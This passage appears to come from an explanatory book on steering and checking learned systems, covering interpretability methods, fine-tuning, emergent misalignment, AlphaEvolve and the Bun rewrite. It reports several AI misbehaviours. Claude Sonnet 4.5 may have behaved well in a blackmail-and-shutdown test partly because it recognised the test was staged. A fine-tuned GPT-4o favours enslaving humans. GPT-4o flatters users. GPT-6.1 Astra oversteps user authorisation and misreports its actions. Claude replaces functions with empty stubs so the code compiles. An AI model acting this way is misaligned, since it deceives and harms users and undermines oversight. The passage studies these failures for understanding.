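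To lower this loss, a network trained only to predict words needs to learn features that nobody specified. Suppose the next word in a review is "great" half the time and "awful" half the time. A network that ignores the rest of the review can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it keeps track of whether the reviewer is pleased and can give the right word a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Similarly, predicting the word after "The capital of France is" requires some knowledge of geography.

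### A unit that tracks opinion

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, found a feature of this kind in an early language model. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes how they trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and predicted one byte at a time, which in English text is usually one character. Training took about a month on four graphics cards and brought the average loss down to 1.12 *bits* per byte. Bits use logarithms to base 2, so giving the correct byte a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 1 bit. At 1.12 bits, the network was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely characters.

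The researchers then used the 4,096 units as inputs to a logistic classifier, like the one in the junk filter, and trained it to sort reviews into positive and negative. It needed very few labelled reviews. On one set of sentences about films, a dozen or so labels were enough to match some older systems trained on the whole set. This suggested that only a few units mattered, and when the researchers compared the units' contributions, they found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself.

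On IMDb film reviews, a single threshold on that unit separated positive from negative with 92.30% accuracy. All 4,096 units together reached 92.88%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%. The unit formed without any training on sentiment, but the researchers needed labels to find it and set the threshold, as Le and colleagues had for their face unit in 2012.

They also tested whether the unit affected what the network wrote, by holding it at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. With the unit at 1, the reviews were favourable ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1, they were complaints, although some included praise, and one began "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggested that the praise appeared because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a handful of samples and did not report how often the method worked,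 but the test shows that the unit influenced the text and did not merely reflect it.

The network learned little beyond what its training data of product reviews required. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, it reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that only counted common words and short phrases. One reason may be that product reviews contain little about hospitality or location. The network also did badly at judging whether two picture captions had similar meanings, since captions hardly resemble product reviews. Radford and colleagues were not certain why the network represented sentiment in a single unit.

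### Finding features in larger models

In large language models, a unit usually responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern of values across many units. Suppose two units represent law, cooking and football with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the value −0.5 for both cooking and football, so nobody can tell them apart from that unit alone.

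Researchers separate such patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the internal numbers, or *activations*, of the first. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

x̂ = b + Wz

cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z

Here x is the list of activations, and z is the list of feature strengths, which cannot be negative. The columns of W are the features' patterns, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than activations. As in the 2012 face network, training minimizes a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. With the three patterns above, a sparse autoencoder can describe the activations (−0.5, 0.87) with the cooking feature alone, at strength 1. This method applies the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photographs to a network's activations.

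The algorithm returns the features without names. People, or another language model, label each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. They can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the model's activations while it writes. If the text changes in line with the label, the feature affects the output. Radford's test of the sentiment unit used the same principle.

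But the method has often failed to beat simpler ones. The usual comparison is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a property directly from the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports results that looked promising until the researchers improved the ordinary probes, which then did just as well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Ordinary probes were better on questions like those in training. On other collections of questions, only some of the autoencoder features still worked.

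Researchers also disagree about steering. *AxBench* (2025) concluded that even simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods. The choice of features may explain some of the difference. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders steer well if one selects the right features, but researchers still have to find those features.

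A feature's label can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on the passages where a feature is strongest may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes. For example, turning up a feature that is strong in letters of apology might make the text more formal without adding any apology. A programmer who set the king-safety term to zero in Stockfish's old evaluation knew which judgement had changed, but someone who steers a feature has to measure the effect to find out.

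### Words inside the network

A newer method looks for patterns that make particular words more likely. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call it the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they applied it to several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

At each position in a text, the network holds a list of activations, h, which every layer updates. The researchers measured how a small change in h at a given layer would change the final layer's activations, at that position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then computes

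word scores = W × J × h

where W is the table that the network itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that the current activations would, on average, make the network more likely to write, now or later. The averaging matters because a change might favour a word in one prompt only by accident.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. To test whether this pattern affects the answer, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activations contained and swapped the two amounts. They changed nothing else, and Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency,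 so these computations all used one shared pattern. Nobody designed this arrangement, which emerged during training according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

These word patterns make up only a small part of what the network represents. Gurnee and colleagues divided Claude's pattern for a concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6–7% of the variation. They then asked Claude to pick an item from a category, such as a sport, and replaced the pattern for the item it chose with the pattern for another.

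| What the researchers exchanged | Share of trials in which the new item was among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own patterns | 88% |
| The part of the concept that the lens could express | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder is still useful, however. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest word patterns left grammar and simple factual recall nearly intact but reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. Editing one of these patterns may therefore change a model's answers about a subject without changing what it does.

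The lens also raised a doubt about safety tests. In one invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's e-mail, and the messages reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never tried blackmail in this test. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the e-mails, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good result may therefore have depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing patterns puts a network into a state it may never reach in ordinary use.

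Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. However, the lens can only find concepts named by a single token, and its results in the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will use the word patterns. They recommend the lens as one way to monitor a model and do not claim that it would reveal every harmful plan.

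### Four ways to change the behaviour

A network trained only to predict text continues whatever it receives. If its input is a question, it may well add more questions, because many documents are lists of questions. Companies use four main methods to turn such a network into an assistant and to adjust it later.

The quickest way to change a language model's behavior is to put instructions in the prompt. A company can place a *system prompt* before every conversation, and users can add instructions of their own. This leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to undo. But an instruction is only part of the text from which the network computes its answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to ignore a concept while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The concept's word pattern in the network was weaker than when they told Claude to think about the concept, but stronger than when they never mentioned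 it.

Fine-tuning on examples changes the network's weights. People or existing models write good responses to a range of requests, and the network trains on them with the same objective as before. It then tends to respond similarly to requests outside the examples. How far it generalizes depends on its inductive bias.

The third method is *reinforcement learning* from ratings. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In a simple version, the correction to each weight is

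step size × (rating − average rating) × slope

where the slope is the effect of that weight on the logarithm of the response's probability. Nobody has to write the ideal response, but somebody has to decide what earns a high rating. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

The fourth method is to use written principles in training. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a document that it calls a constitution. Developers use the principles to write or rate training examples, the examples change the weights, and the weights determine the answers. People wrote these documents and can edit them, as with ELIZA's script. But ELIZA compares its rules with every message and carries out the one that fits, while a language model has no component that looks up a principle it was trained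 on and applies it. In training, a principle therefore serves as evidence about what to do, like the labelled messages in the junk filter. It can work well and still fail to cover a case that the people who wrote it thought obvious.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues collected partly finished tasks from ten thousand training prompts for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and added a question to each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the model twenty principles from the constitution and had it write a reflection applying the relevant ones to the task. Then they deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model on the reflections alone. They did not train it on better ways of doing the tasks.

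They tested the result without asking for reflection. In 27 test cases, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code. In another 100, the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1.

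| | Before training | After training | After training, with patterns for ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest, and removing the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth" reversed most of the improvement in the bug reports. It reversed less of the improvement on the hidden aims. Removing the patterns raised the trained model's score there from 0.05 to 0.23, but not all of that increase came from losing what training had added, because the untrained model's score also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48. The principles had affected behaviour through features inside the network, even in situations where nobody mentioned them. But training did not bring either score down to 0. If a hand-written rule against false reports still let some through, its programmer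 could trace them to a line of code or a missing condition, whereas the corresponding step here is to train the model again and measure the result.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more broadly than its designers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the response contains an undisclosed security hole. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

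*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments that help to explain this. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the security holes alone were not enough. The effect seems to depend on the response harming a user who asked for ordinary help. The 6,000 examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "harm the user". Nothing in the data excluded the broad rule, so the network's inductive bias determined how far the behaviour spread.

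Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the network by using sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that they describe as misaligned personas, or types of character. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. On this account, the network had already learned from its original text how malicious characters talk, and training on insecure code strengthened those features.

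*Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives a rival explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" a model's safety training. Erosion may explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models without any safety training.

The persona explanation gained support from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a study of four models whose weights are public. The harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates. This is better evidence for steering than most of the general comparisons provide, though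 it concerns a behaviour whose features the researchers had already located.

They also traced the features to a sample of one million web documents and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial requests and responses based on the same content did. Perhaps a malicious response to a request is evidence of how the assistant itself responds in a way that a story about a villain is not. If so, removing every villain from the training text would take a lot of work and might be unnecessary.

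Wang and colleagues restored the model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on only a few hundred harmless examples. But developers can make such a repair only after they notice the problem, and a test of coding ability would not have revealed how the model answered questions about other subjects.

### The flattering update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be *sycophantic*, which OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

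The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in its own tests. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The effect of such a change can be abrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that two possible responses get these ratings:

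| | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank response | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Flattering response | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank response with the first pair of weights and the flattering one with the second. It can favour flattery even if nobody wants it to. This resembles the rolling stop that Tesla's network learned. In both cases, the training signal recorded what people did or liked, but the designers wanted something else.

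OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

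Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because it went back to the old weights instead of removing the flattery from the new ones, it presumably lost the update's improvements as well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from the other changes. ECMWF's engineers had run such an experiment when they retrained their network without the bound on rainfall.

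### Steerable enough for daily use

Despite these failures, people have some control over language models. ELIZA could keep up a conversation only in a role that required almost no knowledge. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots for many purposes, and they can change the tone, language or length of an answer by asking. Training on a few hundred examples reversed emergent misalignment, reflections on written principles lowered one deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a new system prompt reduced ChatGPT's flattery overnight. This much control is probably enough for most everyday tasks, where a person reads the answer and can ask again.

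However, the flattering version was also popular, so the number of users is weaker evidence than it seems. A method that usually works also doesn't set a firm limit on what a model does. A hand-written filter can reliably block a particular phrase, but it can't recognise every flattering answer or every occasion when a model should ask before acting.

That last requirement matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools while nobody checks each step. It was one of the reasons OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that it gave false accounts of what it had done more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1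 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

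The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent work through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The user may want the agent to get past an expired password, but a missing permission should stop it, and training that rewards finishing the task may favour getting past both. OpenAI has not published the tests or established that training had this effect.

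The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was not a very strict standard, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reports. Even so, OpenAI detected the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before the public had the model, whereas in 2025 it had no test for flattery and learned of the problem from users. The company planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

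## Programs written by learned systems

Language models can write computer code. That code is an ordinary program, with rules that anyone can read and edit, even though a learned system wrote it. Whether people can predict and control it as well as a hand-written program depends largely on how long it is and whether anyone reads it.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by proposing changes and keeping those that score well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

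1. People supply a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and mark the parts that may change. They also write a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model responds with edits, each giving a piece of the old code and its replacement.
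4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the result. It can run easy tests first, so that faulty versions waste little time.
5. It stores promising versions with their scores and starts again. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplied most of the suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and supplied better ones. The loop does not change their weights. Older systems of this kind altered programs with hand-written operations, which are hard to design, whereas a language model has already learned from its training text what a sensible edit looks like. The selection also matters. When the researchers asked the models to improve the same starting program repeatedly, without building on earlier results, performance was clearly worse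 on both mathematical problems they tried.

The scoring function serves the same purpose as the objective in training. AlphaEvolve therefore can't work on problems for which nobody can write an automatic scoring function. A program that exploits a flaw in the score would also survive selection, much as Samuel's checkers program could have learned to count the squares on the board.

### A rule for filling machines

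Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve on the program that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle, and Google calls the idle part "stranded". AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in use and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and m is the same fraction for memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

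| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| 20 processors, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 18 processors, 2 GB |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 processors, 72 GB |

The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the two fractions are equal and to more than 2 when they differ. They count heavily against the second machine, where the job would leave 18 processors with hardly any memory. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

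AlphaEvolve got its scores from a simulator that replayed past workloads. The researchers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google introduced it in all its data centres. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

Google DeepMind also lists the advantages of readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Engineers can see how the rule reaches a score, trace a bad decision to one of the rule's terms, predict its behavior, and install it like any other code. Novikov and colleagues state in the white paper that the team chose this rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network to make the assignments, and that the rule also performed better. They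 give no figures for that comparison, so outsiders cannot check whether the team got readable code without losing performance.

This rule is short enough that its behavior is predictable again. Anyone can calculate its score for a job and a machine that nobody has tried. A reader can also see that it would fail if a job requested no memory, because m would be 0 and c/m would divide by zero. Presumably other code excludes such jobs. However bad its scores, the rule can't put a job on a machine that lacks room for it, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

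However, nobody could work out the 0.7% figure from the formula alone, because it depends on which jobs arrive and which machines are free. The engineers had to test the formula in simulation and then measure its effect in use. A data centre with a different mix of jobs might gain less.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each unit of data users ask it to save. These are the company's own results, and the update gives no new figure for the scheduling rule.

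Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of the chip designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Engineers can read such a design but may still struggle to tell whether it is correct, so they need other checks. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code that runs language models, it compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

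### Half a million lines in eleven days

Experts cannot give close attention to every line of a large program. Bun, a popular tool for building and running JavaScript software, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. A program that uses memory after releasing it may crash or corrupt data, and Bun had many faults of this kind. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code that could cause them.

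In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days under his supervision, with up to 64 copies working at once. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He has an interest in the result because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but he describes the failures in some detail.

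He began with a guide for translating Zig into Rust and a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. One copy of the model wrote each file and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Among other things, they caught code that freed memory that another component still needed.

The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. At first the model removed some by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing useful. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

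The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which made over a million checks on each operating system. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner accepted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. He also compared much of the Rust code with the original himself, but he does not claim to have read it all. The change added about a million lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

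By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the instruction inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` and its contents are left out of the released version. One `debug_assert!` contained an instruction that added a file to a list for live updates, so the feature worked in the developers' version but sometimes failed for users. In another case, the model had written 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

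Nobody had predicted these faults, but they were much easier to fix than KataGo's blind spot or the false rain in ECMWF's forecasts. Once the developers found the wrong number, they could change it without retraining anything. They regained this kind of control even though nobody had read the whole program.

The team continued to look for faults after the translation. It completed 11 rounds of automated security review and ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 corrections. About 4% of the Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory.

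The new version seems to work well in practice. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the tool. Willison (2026) also noted the stable release in August. Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the old release under its conditions, but wrote that people still need to audit the unsafe code and review the translation in manageable pieces.

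Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, questions in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since copies of the model reviewed every change and Sumner read part of the result, but the 19 faults support Kelley's point about the tests. Sumner's best answer is that the Rust compiler catches many memory errors that the tests had missed. However, the compiler cannot catch valid code that does the wrong thing.

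Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the new program should do what the old one does. When a model writes a program from scratch, it has no original to match, and people also have to write the tests.

### Who reads the code

Most model-written code reaches companies in much smaller pieces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

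The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and that company-wide changes produced the rest of the increase. They also consider the company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools, an unusually favourable place for such gains.

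The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

At these rates, 11 of every 100 pull requests used to be merged without human review. There are now 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 are merged without human review, roughly nine times as many. The share of pull requests that a human approved without comment stayed at about half, and such an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

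Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to change later. Google valued the readability of its scheduling rule, but readable code is of little use to a company if nobody reads it.

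### Code that comes with a proof

A proof is a stronger check than tests or review, for ordinary code as for networks. The scheduling rule is short enough to give an example, which is that its score is always below −2:

(m − c)² ≥ 0

m² + c² ≥ 2mc

m/c + c/m ≥ 2

The first line holds because a square is never negative, and expanding the square gives the second. If c and m are both positive, dividing by mc gives the third. Adding c and m then makes the total more than 2, so the score is below −2.

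A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It would reject the division until someone added the condition that c and m are positive. Writing the proof would therefore reveal the problem with a job that requests no memory, which testers could easily miss. Proofs about ordinary code can also follow the program line by line, but the verifiers for collision avoidance networks had to search through combinations of units.

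Programmers can write such proofs in languages like Dafny and Lean, or with Verus, a tool for Rust, but the work is slow. A language model can write the program and the proof together, and try again whenever the checker finds a mistake. This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, with the checker's result as the score. Because the checker rejects faulty proofs, people don't need to trust the model or read its proof, but they do need to trust the checker and read the *specification*, the exact statement of what the program must do.

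For *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of problems, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. Most problems called for something closer to a single function than to a program like Bun. Newer models can probably do better.

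Writing the specification will remain difficult even with better models. Suppose it requires a scheduler never to put a job on a machine without enough room. A checker would accept a program that never starts any job. A second requirement, that every job must start if some machine has room for it, rules that program out but still allows one that places jobs so that half the memory can't be used. Nobody can prove that a rule will recover 0.7% of capacity next year without assuming which jobs people will submit.

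For Bun, the obvious specification is that the Rust version must do the same as the Zig version on every input. Proving this would have exposed the missing instruction and the wrong number, but it would also have required the Rust version to reproduce the Zig version's crashes, which were the reason for the translation. Bun is also supposed to behave like Node.js, an older tool it can replace, and the team checks this largely with Node's own tests. It added 1,517 of them in version 1.4 and still does not claim full compatibility (Bun, 2026). To replace those tests with a proof, people would first have to write down exactly what Node does and decide which of its oddities Bun should copy.

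## Three arguments about learning and programming

People often make three claims about learned systems without looking at any particular one. All three are partly right, and experience with game programs, weather forecasts and cars shows where each goes too far. The first claim is that a machine can only do what people put into it. The second is that general learning methods always beat human knowledge in the end. The third is that learned systems are "grown", so their makers can't choose what they get.

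### What people put into a machine

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known version of the oldest argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine could not originate anything, she wrote, but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". When people use this remark against learning machines, they usually argue as follows:

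1. People supply a machine's instructions and data.
2. Everything the machine does follows from those instructions and data.
3. So it can't do anything its makers did not foresee, and they stay in control of it.

Lovelace didn't go that far. In the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew the steps. She hoped it would remove errors from astronomy, where different calculations of about 295 numbers describing the moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101.

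The mathematician Turing (1950) replied to the argument by saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the argument rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. His example was a small program he had written, which answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to predict its reply to an untried number from its other replies. The program did not learn. Someone with the code could have worked out each reply by following the steps, but that amounts to running the program.

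The argument therefore confuses determining what a machine does with foreseeing it. What people put into a machine can determine behavior they don't foresee. The rules of chess determine whether either side can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. Likewise, the learned junk filter's unexpected treatment of strangers' mail followed from its two training messages by simple arithmetic.

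Turing also proposed a way to build a machine without writing down everything it should do. He estimated that some sixty people, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and educating it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

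One might object that a machine's rules can't change, because they must already describe how it will react to everything that happens to it. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. In the junk filter, the weights change after every message, but the line of code that updates them stays the same.

He also pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can get no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted to add another channel, such as orders in a symbolic language. Language models avoid this limit differently, because every word of their training text gives the learning algorithm the correct answer to a prediction.

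### Wiener and Samuel

Other researchers shared Turing's hope that machines would do something new. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers in the early 1950s often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for "originality". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a danger in that capacity.

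Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the claim that machines can produce only what people have put into them, along with the comfort people took from it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they might do so too late, just as a driver with working brakes might see a wall too late to stop. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener also warned that a machine trained on war games could win on points and still sacrifice everything its country cared about, if the rules for winning did not match what people wanted.

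Arthur Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September; Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what has been put into it. Its programmer specifies its apparent intentions in advance, along with the rules it uses to derive subsidiary ones.

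This describes Samuel's own program well. He set the main aim, a lead in pieces, by hand. The program used his learning procedure to derive a subsidiary aim from the main one, giving large weight to mobility and control of the centre.

Tesla's driving network fits the description less well. Its engineers wanted a car that drives well, but they specified agreement with selected human drivers. Rolling through stop signs follows from that specification, so on Samuel's account the engineers intended it, even though they then had to train it away. The language model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code is a more extreme case, because it gave some answers in favor of enslaving humans, which nobody had specified. Samuel's claim is false if "intention" covers only what the programmers wanted, and although it holds if the word covers whatever follows from a specification, it is then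 no longer reassuring.

Wiener overstated his case too. He wrote that the checkers programs had escaped the completely effective control of the man who made them. But Samuel could still change his program's features, reset its weights or switch it off, even after losing to it. Wiener's point about timing has held up better. OpenAI undid ChatGPT's flattering update, but people had been using it for two or three days before the company acted.

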